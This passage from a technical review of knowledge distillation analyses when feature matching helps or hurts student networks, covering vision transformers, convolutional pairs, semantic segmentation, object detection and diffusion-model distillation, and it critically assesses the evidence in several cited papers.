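where $U_g$ is a factor shared within the group, ε belongs to that unit alone and $U_3$ is shared by all the units. The constants $t_d$, $t_o$ and δ set the strength of each part. The teacher has the same number of units and the same group factors, but lacks $U_3$. The student sees a new input at every step and learns only from the teacher's outputs, without labels.

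Hara and Hino compare the imitation error $E_{ts} = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(t-s)^2]$ with the task error $E_{t_0s} = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(t_0-s)^2]$. They prove that the imitation error does not depend on δ at any moment of training, because neither the teacher nor the student's updates contain $U_3$. The task error always rises with δ, and for large networks it rises roughly in proportion to the number of units in the true teacher. With 12 units and δ = 0.15, the task error ended about 0.27 above the imitation error, and enlarging the student barely changed this gap.

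The calculation of the student's progress assumes that units within a group are interchangeable and that certain correlations stay at zero. The imitation error is independent of δ even without these assumptions.

A large gap does not mean that the task error stands still while imitation improves. In this model at δ = 0.15, the average product of the student's output with the correct answer is about 96% of its average product with the teacher's output. As the student learns to follow the teacher, both errors fall, and the task error simply levels off higher up. The general relation between them is

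$$E_{t_0s} = E_{ts} + E_{t_0t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

where $E_{t_0t}$ is the teacher's own task error. When imitation is perfect, the student's task error equals the teacher's.

The task error can stay level or rise while the imitation error falls only if the last term grows by at least as much as the imitation error shrinks. This happens when imitation changes student outputs that were better than the teacher's. Suppose the correct output for some input is 1, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 1. Moving the student's output to 0 lowers its imitation error from 0.5 to 0 and raises its task error from 0 to 0.5. Stanton and colleagues' self-distilled students may have lost their advantage over the teacher in this way.

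In practice, most students also train on labels, which can supply information the teacher misses, so the limit is less strict for them than in this model. Hara and Hino also measure imitation only at the outputs, but a teacher's intermediate features may contain information that its own classifier doesn't use. A student that copies those features and learns to use them differently could do better than the teacher.

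## When the student is too narrow to hold the teacher's features

Small vision transformers usually save computation by giving each token fewer channels. DeiT-Tiny, a common student, has 192 channels per token and 5.7 million parameters. CaiT-S24, a common teacher for it, has 384 channels and 47 million parameters. Full-feature matching trains the student to match the teacher's 384 numbers per token using its own 192, and at the last layer this has tended to make the student worse.

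### Matching the last layer

Tian, Xu and Li (2025), in *Distillation Dynamics*, trained DeiT-Tiny on ImageNet with CaiT-S24 as the teacher. Without a teacher, the student reached 74.86% accuracy. All the distilled students learned from the labels and from the teacher's outputs, with a temperature of 1 and a weight of 0.9 for the outputs. Some also had a feature loss with a weight of 0.2, in one of two forms. The projector form followed FitNets and mapped the student's 192 channels to the teacher's 384. The spectral form came from the same group's earlier method, *SpectralKD* (2024). It averages neighbouring teacher channels until 192 remain, applies a Fourier transform across image positions, and takes the squared error between the teacher's and student's results.

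| Layers matched, in addition to logit distillation | Projector | Spectral |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.99% | 76.99% |
| First | 76.86% | 77.00% |
| Last | 76.72% | 76.83% |
| First and last | 76.80% | 77.08% |
| Last eight | | 76.69% |

These differences are small. With last-layer matching, the student classified between 80 and 135 fewer of the 50,000 validation images correctly, and each setting has a single accuracy figure. Further comparisons strengthen the evidence because last-layer matching lowered accuracy in all of them. After 500 passes through the data instead of 300, the student reached 78.07% with logit distillation and 77.59% when it also matched the last layer. With ViT-Large as the teacher, the figures were 76.85% and 76.58%. The largest drop came with a ViT-Base teacher that had been trained to reconstruct masked images but not to classify them. Its uninformative logits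 lowered the student's accuracy to 72.35%, and matching its last layer as well lowered it to 67.05%.

Halving the loss weight from 0.2 to 0.1 lowered the spectral student's accuracy to 76.48%. Tian and colleagues infer that the teacher's last layer pushes the student in the wrong direction even at a low weight. Random variation between runs is a simpler explanation, because accuracy is 76.99% at a weight of zero, and their explanation would require it to fall by half a point and then mostly recover as the weight rises from 0 to 0.2. Such variation would also make the small differences in the table less certain.

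The agreement between the two losses is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the spectral loss is nearly a plain squared error on the averaged teacher channels. A Fourier transform preserves the total squared difference between two signals, up to a constant factor, and keeping only the non-redundant half of the frequencies at most doubles the weight of some frequencies relative to others. The averaged target has 192 channels, the same number as the student, so a shortage of channels cannot by itself explain why matching it didn't help.

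Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViTKD*, had already found larger losses when they matched features without distilling the logits. Their teacher was DeiT-Small, which has 12 layers like DeiT-Tiny but 384 channels, and they used a linear projector:

| Layers matched | DeiT-Tiny accuracy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.42% | |
| Last | 73.36% | −1.06 |
| Last six | 73.76% | −0.66 |
| All twelve | 74.24% | −0.18 |
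| First two | 75.12% | +0.70 |

The student is half as wide as the teacher at every layer, yet matching the first two layers helped. Width alone therefore can't explain why the result was different for the last layers.

### The fall and rise of entropy

Tian, Xu and Li looked for that difference in how the teacher's channel values spread out. At each position in a layer, they sorted the values into 100 bins that covered the range of activations in the whole network. With $p_n$ for the share of channels in bin n, the entropy is

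$$E = -\sum_n p_n \log_2 p_n$$

Entropy is zero when all the channels fall into one bin and highest when they spread evenly over many. In CaiT-S24, averaged over 32 pictures, it falls from the first layer to about the eighth or ninth, then rises until the 24th and last. Tian and colleagues interpret this as the network first compressing the picture, then expanding the result across all its channels to prepare for classification. They argue that a student with half the channels cannot reproduce the expansion.

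The average activation size falls and rises in the same way as the entropy, which they take as confirmation. But the two curves are not independent, because every layer uses the same bins. Suppose four channels have the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the bins are 2 wide. The values fill four bins, so the entropy is 2 bits. Halving every value gives 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, which fill only two bins, so the entropy drops to 1 bit although no information has been lost. A layer with smaller activations will therefore tend to have lower entropy, whatever it encodes.

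The team also tracked the student's entropy during training. With logit distillation alone, entropy at first mostly rose from layer to layer. A dip in the middle layers appeared by the 120th pass, and the finished student had a clear minimum around its fourth or fifth layer, so the network learns this pattern during training. When the team matched the last layer, its entropy started unusually low and rose slowly. Tian and colleagues interpret this as a conflict between the feature loss and the classification loss that disrupts the student's normal development.

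The results from their other students make this an unlikely reason for the lower accuracy. The student matched at the first layer never developed the dip but still reached 77.00%. The student matched at both ends had almost no dip and reached 77.08%, the highest accuracy of all the students trained for 300 passes.

### One picture and many pictures

The group's ICML 2026 follow-up, *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, uses two standard tools to measure more directly how much room the teacher's features need.

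Singular value decomposition can be applied to one picture at a time. Put the picture's N tokens in the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the D channels. The decomposition writes $X = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in channel space. The first captures as much of the features' energy as any single direction can, the second captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on. The singular values $\sigma_i$ in Σ give the energy along each direction as $\sigma_i^2$, so the share captured by the first d directions is

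$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_D^2}$$

No other d directions capture more, so this is also the best a student with d channels and a linear projector could do if it had to match only this picture.

In the last layer of CaiT-S24, 61 directions capture at least 95% of the energy for 99% of pictures, and 29 are enough for the average picture. The decomposition chooses these directions separately for each picture, whereas a trained projector is the same for all of them, so these counts don't show that a student with 192 channels has enough room. The first version of *From Low-Rank Features to Encoding Mismatch* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concluded that it did, and stated that a single shared projector of this size would serve nearly all pictures.

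Principal component analysis finds directions shared across many pictures by doing essentially the same calculation on all their tokens together, usually after subtracting the average. The ICML paper added this analysis, which raised the number of directions needed from 61 to 302, in a teacher with 384 channels.

A toy example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose three pictures of equal energy have features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each picture alone needs one dimension. If all three must share a single direction, given by the unit vector $u = (u_1, u_2, u_3)$, it captures $u_1^2$ of the first picture's energy, $u_2^2$ of the second's and $u_3^2$ of the third's. These add up to 1 out of a total of 3, so a fixed one-dimensional interface captures a third of the energy whichever direction we choose. Two fixed dimensions capture two thirds, and capturing all of it takes three.

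Tian and colleagues call this subspace rotation, and they found it in every transformer they examined, including self-supervised networks and networks trained on pictures with captions. But part of the contrast follows from the size of the matrices. CaiT-S24 has only 196 patch tokens per picture, and a matrix with 196 rows cannot have more than 196 dimensions, however many channels it has. The last layer of Swin-Small, another vision transformer, has 768 channels but only 49 positions, so needing just 33 dimensions for 99% of a picture's energy is less remarkable than a comparison with 768 suggests.

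The figure of 302 also comes from a strict requirement, that 99% of pictures keep at least 95% of their energy. With 192 shared dimensions, more than 1% of pictures would lose over 5% of their energy, but a typical picture may lose much less. As the two-feature example showed, the lost energy may or may not matter for classification.

### Lift and WideLast

The ICML paper tests two changes to the student. Lift adds a linear layer after the last block that converts 192 channels to 384. Unlike an ordinary projector, this layer stays in the finished network, and the classifier works on its output. Lift adds 4.65% to the parameters, mostly in the larger classifier, and 1.17% to the computation. WideLast rebuilds the last of the student's 12 blocks with 384 channels, which adds 26.6% to the parameters and 23.2% to the computation. In both cases the loss is the squared difference from the teacher's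 last layer, after normalising each token's features in both networks.

A linear layer cannot create new dimensions, so Lift's output has 384 channels but still lies in a subspace of 192 dimensions. If 302 dimensions are necessary, Lift cannot provide them. The block in WideLast is non-linear, so it can. For example, suppose a student has two channels for the three pictures above and represents them by unit vectors at 120° to one another. A linear projector still captures only two thirds of the teacher's energy. But each vector's inner product is 1 with itself and −½ with either of the others, so a layer that computes its inner products with all three vectors and sets negative values to zero returns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) exactly.

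*From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch* gives its best results as 77.53% for Lift (with the spectral loss) and 78.23% for WideLast, against 74.86% for DeiT-Tiny. That baseline had no teacher, so the totals combine several sources of gain. The table separates them, using the figures from *Distillation Dynamics* for the unmodified student's logit distillation:

| Student | No teacher | Features only | Logits only | Logits and features |
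| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 74.86% | 75.07% | 76.99% | 76.72–76.83% |
| Lift | 75.41% | 76.61% | 77.23% | 77.50% |
| WideLast | 75.54% | 77.15% | 77.88% | 78.23% |

The feature loss is squared error for Lift and WideLast, and spectral for DeiT-Tiny with features only. WideLast gains 3.37 points in total, of which 2.13 come from logit distillation of the unmodified student, 0.89 from widening the last block, and 0.35 from the feature loss. For Lift, the corresponding steps add 2.13, 0.24 and 0.27 points. Feature matching adds much more when used without logit distillation, 1.61 points for WideLast and 1.20 for Lift, so most of its benefit can also be obtained from the logits.

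Lift's 0.27-point gain depends on the loss weight, which was set to 0.3. At 0.2, the weight used in most of the earlier experiments, the student trained with both losses reached 77.15%, slightly below logit distillation alone.

In the results above, Lift also classifies from the average of the patch tokens, while the standard DeiT-Tiny uses its class token. With the class token, Lift reached 74.60% without a teacher and 76.62% with logit distillation, in both cases lower than the unmodified student. Average pooling may therefore be responsible for Lift's advantage, and training an unmodified DeiT-Tiny with average pooling would test this.

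WideLast has a better control. Tian and colleagues trained a DeiT-Tiny with 219 channels in every layer, which has slightly more parameters than WideLast:

| Student | Parameters | No teacher | Spectral matching only | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 5.72M | 74.86% | 75.07% | 0.21 |
| 219 channels throughout | 7.37M | 75.15% | 75.61% | 0.46 |
| Lift | 5.98M | 75.41% | 76.40% | 0.99 |
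| WideLast | 7.24M | 75.54% | 76.53% | 0.99 |

The strongest evidence for the width account is that extra width at the matched layer helped more than the same number of parameters spread over the network. But a shortage of dimensions does not explain why Lift, which added no dimensions, gained as much from matching as WideLast did. Nor does it explain why Lift's gain rose from 0.64 points with 256 output channels to 1.25 with 448, which is wider than the teacher.

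The position of the classifier may explain them better. In an ordinary student, the classifier never receives the projected features that the loss compares with the teacher's. Lift and SimKD both keep the projector and feed those features to the classifier.

Other teachers gave mixed results. With DeiT-Small as the teacher, squared-error matching raised Lift to 76.22% but WideLast only to 75.66%, barely above its 75.54% without a teacher. In the *ViTKD* experiments, Yang and colleagues found negative transfer, in which matching lowers the student's accuracy. Matching the last layer of DeiT III-Small, a teacher pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, lowered DeiT-Tiny from 74.42% to 73.72%. Distilling the same teacher's logits raised the student to 76.01%, so the teacher clearly had useful knowledge to transfer. Its pre-training does not obviously explain the drop, since matching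 the last layer of DeiT-Small, which had no such pre-training, lowered the student's accuracy more.

A student with a wider last block gained from a teacher of this kind. In the 2025 version of the Lift and WideLast experiments, WideLast reached 75.54% without a teacher, 75.82% with squared-error matching to DeiT III-Small, and 76.50% with spectral matching.

### What a flat channel spectrum can show

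Both of the group's papers also rely on a Fourier transform across the channels of a single token. For a token with channel values $x_0, \ldots, x_{D-1}$, the energy at frequency k is

$$|F_k|^2 = \Big|\sum_{c=0}^{D-1} x_c\, e^{-2\pi i k c/D}\Big|^2$$

Tian and colleagues found a nearly flat spectrum in the last layer of every transformer they tested. Capturing 80% of the energy takes about 80% of the frequencies, and capturing 90% takes about 90%. They conclude that each token uses almost all the teacher's channels, which a narrower student cannot match.

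A random vector has the same kind of spectrum. If the channel values are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of $s^2$, the expected energy is $Ds^2$ at every frequency. In fact the values need not be random at all, provided that their order is. Take any fixed token and shuffle its channels. For every frequency except zero, the expected energy is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|F_k|^2 = \frac{D\sum_c x_c^2 - \big(\sum_c x_c\big)^2}{D-1}$$

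and k does not appear on the right-hand side. The order of a transformer's channels is essentially arbitrary, so we should expect a nearly flat spectrum whatever the token contains.

The spectrum is a poor measure of how many channels a token uses. If only one of a token's 384 channels is active, its energy is spread evenly across all frequencies, whereas if all 384 have the same value, all the energy is at frequency zero.

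Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the spectrum depends on the order of the channels, so they tested the effect of shuffling them. For each of 14 models, they drew 100 random orders, applied each to every token of 1,000 pictures, and recomputed the spectrum. The share of frequencies needed for 80% of the energy changed by at most 0.0073, and the share needed for 90% by at most 0.0036. The flat spectrum therefore does not depend on the particular order in which the network stores its channels. However, the test cannot show that tokens use most of their channels, because shuffled channels would give a flat spectrum even if each token used only a few.

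A measure that ignores the order of the channels would be more informative, such as $(\sum x_c^2)^2 / \sum x_c^4$, which equals 1 for a token with a single active channel and D when all the channels are equally strong. Even a high value would not prove that the student needs more width. If every token were a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), all the channels would be active, but a student with one channel and a projector could still match the tokens perfectly. The evidence for the width account therefore has to come from the count of shared dimensions and from the trained students.

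### Convolutional pairs with equal widths

In *Distillation Dynamics*, the group used the channel spectrum to explain why feature matching works better between convolutional networks. The last stage of a ResNet-101 had most of its energy at low frequencies, and they took this to mean that convolutional networks leave much of their channel capacity unused. The ICML paper instead reports nearly flat spectra for ResNet-18, 34, 50 and 101. These networks too need far more dimensions to represent many pictures in a shared space than to represent a single picture.

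The newer, simpler explanation is that many standard pairs of convolutional networks differ in depth but end with the same width. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both end with 512 channels, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with 2,048. The student in such a pair has as many dimensions as its teacher, so it can represent all the directions that the teacher's features occupy, even if those directions differ from one picture to the next.

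Tian and colleagues tested this by matching the last layer of a ResNet-18 to that of a teacher. The ResNet-18 reached 70.66% accuracy without a teacher, 71.04% with a ResNet-34 teacher of equal width, and 70.81% with a ResNet-50 teacher four times as wide. The wider teacher helped less, as predicted, but they consider the difference too small to count as strong evidence. The two teachers also differ in block design.

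Equal widths do not guarantee a benefit either. In the CIFAR-100 benchmark described earlier, WRN-40-2 and WRN-16-2 have the same widths, but feature matching still improved the student much less than logit distillation did.

### Causes other than width

A different argument for a minimum width starts from superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. The student with two channels for three pictures was an example. It works when few features are active at once, so that they seldom interfere with one another. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives that a student of width $d_S$ can hold at most $d_S \cdot g(\alpha)$ features, where

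$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

and α is the sparsity, which is close to 1 when features are rarely active. For the language model Pythia-410M, the researchers estimated about 28,700 features and a sparsity of 0.992, and hence a critical width of about 1,065. That is roughly 27 features per dimension, so a student of width 512 would have room for slightly under half of them.

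The researchers distilled the model into students of five widths, and the lowest loss each could reach followed the predicted order. Any theory in which narrower students do worse would predict the same order. The formula fitted the losses closely (R² = 0.993), but only after the researchers had adjusted a slope and an intercept, so five students provide only a weak test of it. Superposition does explain why the number of principal components is not a strict minimum for the student's width, because a network with non-linear layers can store and recover more features than it has channels.

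Some results with vision transformers are hard to explain by width. Yang and colleagues also tried matching the similarities between a picture's tokens in the last layer, $FF^\top/\sqrt{D}$ for a feature matrix $F$, instead of the features themselves. This needs no projector, and the student can use different directions for every picture, so only the number of dimensions per picture matters. In DeiT-Small, 146 dimensions capture 99% of the energy for nearly all pictures, so the student, with 192 channels, was wide enough. Its accuracy still fell by 2.05 points, about twice as much as with direct matching.

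Conversely, a narrow student can gain a lot from a teacher's last features. Miles and colleagues distilled a convolutional network of 84 million parameters, RegNetY-160, into an ordinary DeiT-Tiny and discarded the projector afterwards:

| Projector | Teacher features | DeiT-Tiny accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained | as they are | 76.3% |
| Unconstrained | normalised | 76.9% |
| Orthogonal | as they are | 77.9% |
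| Orthogonal | normalised | 78.3% |

The last student was about as accurate as the best WideLast student, without the additional parameters. The teachers and training procedures differ, so this does not show which method is better. Within the table, however, all the students have the same width, and their accuracy varies by two points depending on the projector and normalisation.

Normalisation may also matter because a few tokens are unusually large. Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *SiNGER* that vision transformers produce such artefacts, which dominate the matching loss and leave the student too little incentive to learn the informative features. With Lift and WideLast, Tian and colleagues used a loss that scales every token to a similar size, which would limit this effect. Their earlier projector loss did not scale the tokens this way, so some of the improvement they attribute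 to width may have come from normalisation.

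## Matching pixel by pixel in segmentation, detection and image generation

Most of the students described so far produced one set of class probabilities per picture. Other tasks need an output at every position. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, pole or bus to each pixel. Object detection draws a labelled box around each object, and many detectors predict the boxes from a grid of positions. An image generator outputs the pixels of a picture. In these tasks the loss can compare the student with its teacher at thousands of positions in one picture, and the result depends on how it combines those comparisons.

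### One loss per pixel

The simplest method for segmentation applies logit distillation at every pixel. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Knowledge Distillation for Dense Prediction*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_i\big)$$

where N is the number of positions, and $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the student's and the teacher's class probabilities at position i. Full-feature matching works in the same way, with a squared error at each position.

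They tested it on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with 2,975 training images, 500 validation images and 19 scored classes. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to the class by the number that at least one of them does, then averages the results over the classes. The teacher scored 78.56%. A half-width ResNet-18 student scored 55.37% with labels alone and 57.07% with the per-pixel loss added, a small gain compared with the gap to the teacher.

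### Background errors and averaged answers

Suppose a 100 × 100 map contains one object covering 10 × 10 positions. An error of 1 at every object position adds 100 × 1² = 100 to the squared-error loss. An error of only 0.1 at each of the 9,900 background positions adds 9,900 × 0.1² = 99. The student may have missed the object completely, yet about half of its loss comes from small errors in the background. The background's share of the gradient can be even larger. Each error e contributes a gradient of 2e, so the sizes add up to 1,980 for the background and 200 for the object. A convolution uses the same filters everywhere, so if the background errors all change those filters in the same direction, their combined effect is nearly ten times that of the object errors.

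A different problem arises when the student cannot tell two inputs apart. If the teacher's value is 0 for one and 1 for the other, a student that answers s to both has a mean squared error of

$$\tfrac12 s^2 + \tfrac12 (1-s)^2$$

The expected squared error is lowest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Always answering 0, or always answering 1, gives 0.5. In general, squared error is lowest when the student outputs the average of the teacher's values over all the inputs that look the same to the student. If a white hair could lie on either of two neighbouring pixels, the student predicts grey for both, and averaging like this across a whole picture blurs it.

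A class probability of 0.5 is a sensible way to express doubt, but a per-pixel loss has no term that favours consistent labels across pixels. If the student cannot tell whether a vehicle is a bus or a truck, it may give each class a probability of about 50% at every pixel. Because of small variations between pixels, it then labels some parts of the vehicle as bus and others as truck.

### Similarities between positions

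Liu, Shu and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of positions. They averaged the features over patches of 2 × 2 positions and computed the cosine similarity between every two patches:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{f_i^\top f_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert f_j\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big(a^{s}_{ij} - a^{t}_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the feature vector of patch i, M is the number of patches, and s and t mark student and teacher. If the teacher gives two parts of a bus similar features, the student has to do so too.

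They also added an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, receives the photograph with a segmentation map and learns to score the teacher's maps above the student's, while the student learns to raise its own score. This judges the map as a whole. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Half-width student, random start | Full-width student, ImageNet start |
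| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 55.37% | 69.10% |
| Per-pixel loss | 57.07% | 70.51% |
| Per-pixel loss and full-feature matching | 58.44% | 71.03% |
| Per-pixel and pairwise losses | 61.52% | 71.78% |
| Per-pixel, pairwise and adversarial losses | 62.35% | 74.08% |

The pairwise loss helped the weaker student far more. It raised that student's score on its training images from 60.67% with labels alone to 66.03%, almost as large a gain as on the validation images. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning the training task better, as with the hints in FitNets.

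Longer training without a teacher achieves part of the same gain. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation with Raw Features for Semantic Segmentation*, trained the same kind of ResNet-18 student for twice as many steps on larger crops. It reached 72.65% with labels alone and 74.23% with structured distillation, so the gain from the teacher shrank from 5.0 points to 1.6.

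The pairwise loss does not correct the imbalance between object and background either. In the 100 × 100 example, about 98% of all pairs join two background positions, and only 0.01% join two positions on the object.

### Normalising each channel over the picture

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-wise Knowledge Distillation for Dense Prediction*, start from the observation that a channel often responds to one kind of object. They apply softmax to each channel across all positions, which turns it into a set of shares that add up to one:

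$$\phi(y_{c,i}) = \frac{\exp(y_{c,i}/T)}{\sum_j \exp(y_{c,j}/T)}, \qquad L_{\text{channel}} = \frac{T^2}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_i \phi(y^{t}_{c,i})\,\log\frac{\phi(y^{t}_{c,i})}{\phi(y^{s}_{c,i})}$$

Here $y_{c,i}$ is the value of channel c at position i, and C is the number of channels. The loss weights each term by the teacher's share, so it concentrates on positions where the teacher's channel responds strongly.

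How far it does so depends on the temperature. Suppose a channel has the value 8 on the 100 object positions and 0 elsewhere. The object's share of the total is 97% at T = 1 but only 7% at T = 4, the temperature that worked best for Shu and colleagues. Softmax removes a constant added to a whole channel, but not a difference in scale. If the object's value is 4 instead of 8, its share at T = 1 falls from 97% to 36%. Shu and colleagues write that softmax removes differences in magnitude between large and small networks, but this is true only of added constants.

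With the full-width ResNet-18 student and the same Cityscapes teacher, they compared several losses on either the outputs or the features:

| Loss | Outputs | Features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 69.10% | 69.10% |
| KL divergence at each position | 71.74% | 70.02% |
| Squared error, no normalisation | 70.83% | 71.37% |
| Squared error, each channel normalised | 71.60% | 71.57% |
| KL divergence, each channel normalised | 74.87% | 74.27% |

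Normalising the channels helped much more with the KL divergence than with squared error. The loss weight may partly explain this, because normalising turns each channel into shares spread over thousands of positions, so each share is tiny and the squared differences are even smaller. The method is still used, for example in *CSCWD* (2026), which builds on it to detect very small objects with lightweight networks.

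### Weighting the object regions

Detection datasets come with boxes around the objects, so a loss can use them to rebalance object and background directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Focal and Global Knowledge Distillation for Detectors*, divide the error inside each box by the size of the box, and the error outside all boxes by the size of the background. Leaving out some weights for individual channels, their feature loss is

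$$L = \alpha\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{boxes}} \frac{a_i\,e_i}{n_{r(i)}} \;+\; \beta\sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{boxes}} \frac{a_i\,e_i}{n_{\text{bg}}}$$

where $e_i$ is the squared feature error at position i, $n_{r(i)}$ the number of positions in the box around i, $n_{\text{bg}}$ the number outside all boxes, and $a_i$ a weight that is larger where the teacher responds strongly. In the 100 × 100 example with every $a_i$ equal to 1, the object's error becomes 100/100 = 1 and the background's 99/9,900 = 0.01. Yang and colleagues set α to twice β, so the object counts 200 times as much.

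They tested the idea on COCO, which has about 120,000 training photographs and 80 classes of object. Detectors are scored from 0 to 100 by average precision (AP), which measures how well they find the objects and how accurately they place the boxes. A RetinaNet detector built on ResNet-50 scored 37.4 without a teacher. Matching features only inside the boxes raised this to 39.3, and matching only the background raised it to 39.2. Matching both with equal weights gave 38.9, and matching both with separate weights gave 39.4.

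The imbalance therefore lowered the score by about half a point, less than one might expect from the arithmetic. A student that matched only the background gained almost as much as one that matched only the objects, so the background also contains useful information. The full method reached 39.6, above the teacher's 38.9.

A loss can also find the important regions without labelled boxes. *KD-DETR* (2022), a method for transformer detectors, weights each point of comparison by the highest class probability that the teacher gives it:

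$$w_i = \max_c\, p^{t}(c \mid i)$$

If the teacher overlooks an object, however, this weighting also makes the student pay little attention to it.

### Gains on newer detectors

Sun and Ohyama (2025), in *CanKD*, let every position in the student's feature map draw on all positions in the teacher's. With $x_i$ for a student feature, $y_j$ for the teacher features and θ, φ and g for learned linear maps, they compute

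$$z_i = \frac1N\sum_j \big(\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(y_j)\big)\, g(y_j) = \Big[\frac1N\sum_j g(y_j)\,\phi(y_j)^\top\Big]\,\theta(x_i)$$

They pass $z_i$ through another linear map, add the result to $x_i$, normalise both networks' features and take the squared error. In the second form of the equation, the bracket depends only on the teacher's features, so the added part is a linear projector that, unlike an ordinary one, changes with every picture.

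The table compares the method with channel-wise distillation on COCO. The channel-wise figures in the first two rows come from Shu and colleagues. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet, and DINO is a recent transformer detector.

| Detector, student ← teacher | Student alone | Channel-wise | CanKD | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 ← ResNeXt-101 | 37.4 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
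| RepPoints, ResNet-50 ← ResNeXt-101 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 42.4 | 44.2 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 ← ResNet-101 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| DINO, Swin-B ← Swin-L | 56.3 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

The gains are large for the older detectors and small for DINO. With the strongest teacher-student pair, CanKD closed only a tenth of the gap between student and teacher, and channel-wise distillation lowered the student's score by 1.6 points.

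Even the older detectors got most of their gain without a special design. For RepPoints, plain squared error on the features raised the score from 38.6 to 41.4. Normalising the features first gave 41.7, and the new projector gave 42.4. All three runs used the loss weight that suited the complete method, so plain squared error might do better with a weight chosen for it.

### Raw features with their size removed

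Liu, Chen and colleagues found something similar in segmentation. With a well-chosen loss weight, plain squared error on the features beat structured distillation, but the right weight differed greatly between networks. To explain this, they treated each whole feature map as one long vector and split the squared error into two parts. If the teacher's vector has length m, the student's has length n, and θ is the angle between them, then

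$$\lVert F_t - F_s\rVert^2 = (m-n)^2 + 2mn\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The first part compares only the overall size of the features, while the second compares their pattern. If the teacher's features are (3, 4), a student with (6, 8) has the right pattern at twice the size and a squared error of 25, while a student with (4, 3) has the right size but the wrong pattern and a squared error of only 2.

Students trained to match only the size did far worse than those trained with the full squared error, and sometimes worse than those trained without distillation. The benefit therefore comes from matching the pattern, but the pattern's weight in the loss, 2mn, depends on how large the two networks' features are. For a ResNet-101 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, the features were small and the squared error was averaged over 16.8 million numbers, so good results needed a loss weight of about 1,000. A weight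 of about 100 was enough for a pair of transformers with larger features.

Their solution is to scale each feature map to length one before taking the squared error:

$$L_{\text{angle}} = \Big\lVert \frac{F_s}{\lVert F_s\rVert} - \frac{F_t}{\lVert F_t\rVert}\Big\rVert^2 = 2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

They also tried scaling each channel, or the features at each position, separately. These are the results for the ResNet-18 student on Cityscapes and on ADE20K, a more varied dataset with 150 classes:

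| Training | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 72.65% | 35.03% |
| Plain squared error | 74.50% | 35.36% |
| Channel-wise distillation | 75.91% | 36.78% |
| Angle at each position | 75.52% | 39.36% |
| Angle of each channel | 76.77% | 38.99% |
| Angle of the whole map | 76.86% | 39.63% |

The whole-map version gained 4.2 points over labels alone on Cityscapes, though some of that comes from the per-pixel output loss used in the same training. Its lead over plain squared error is probably overstated too, because both versions ran with a loss weight of 10, although the researchers had found that the plain version needed about 1,000 for this pair.

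The lead over channel-wise distillation also varies. With another student, DeepLabV3 on ResNet-18, it was 0.1 points on Cityscapes and 2.5 on ADE20K. On COCO, the angular loss brought the RetinaNet student to 41.0, the same as CanKD, while the method that weights object regions reached 40.7. Scaling a whole map by one number doesn't change the balance between object and background, so feature size and loss weight may have mattered more in these comparisons than the background did.

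### From the teacher's images to its distribution

Blur matters most when the output is an image. Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, each of which runs a large network. Distillation tries to compress this into a student that needs one step or a few. The direct approach is to let the teacher turn noise z into an image y, then train the student $G$ to reproduce it:

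$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)}\; d\big(G(z),\,y\big)$$

where d measures the difference between two images. The teacher's sampler is deterministic here, so each z has only one correct answer. But a student that does in one step what took the teacher dozens may fail to separate similar noise inputs that lead to different images, and squared error would then reward an average.

Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, give other reasons for abandoning this loss. The loss ties the student to the teacher's path from noise to image, which limits the student's quality to the teacher's. It also requires a lot of computation, since producing image pairs for 12 million text prompts with the large generator SDXL would take about 700 days on one A100 processor.

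Distribution matching requires only that the student's images, taken together, resemble the teacher's. The student minimises $\text{KL}(p_{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$, whose gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z,t}\Big[\big(s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t) - s_{\text{student}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the student's image with noise added, θ stands for the student's weights, and a score s is the direction in which an image's probability rises fastest. The first score comes from the frozen teacher, and the other comes from a second diffusion model that trains continually on the student's images. Together they move the student's images towards those the teacher assigns high probability and away from those the student produces too often.

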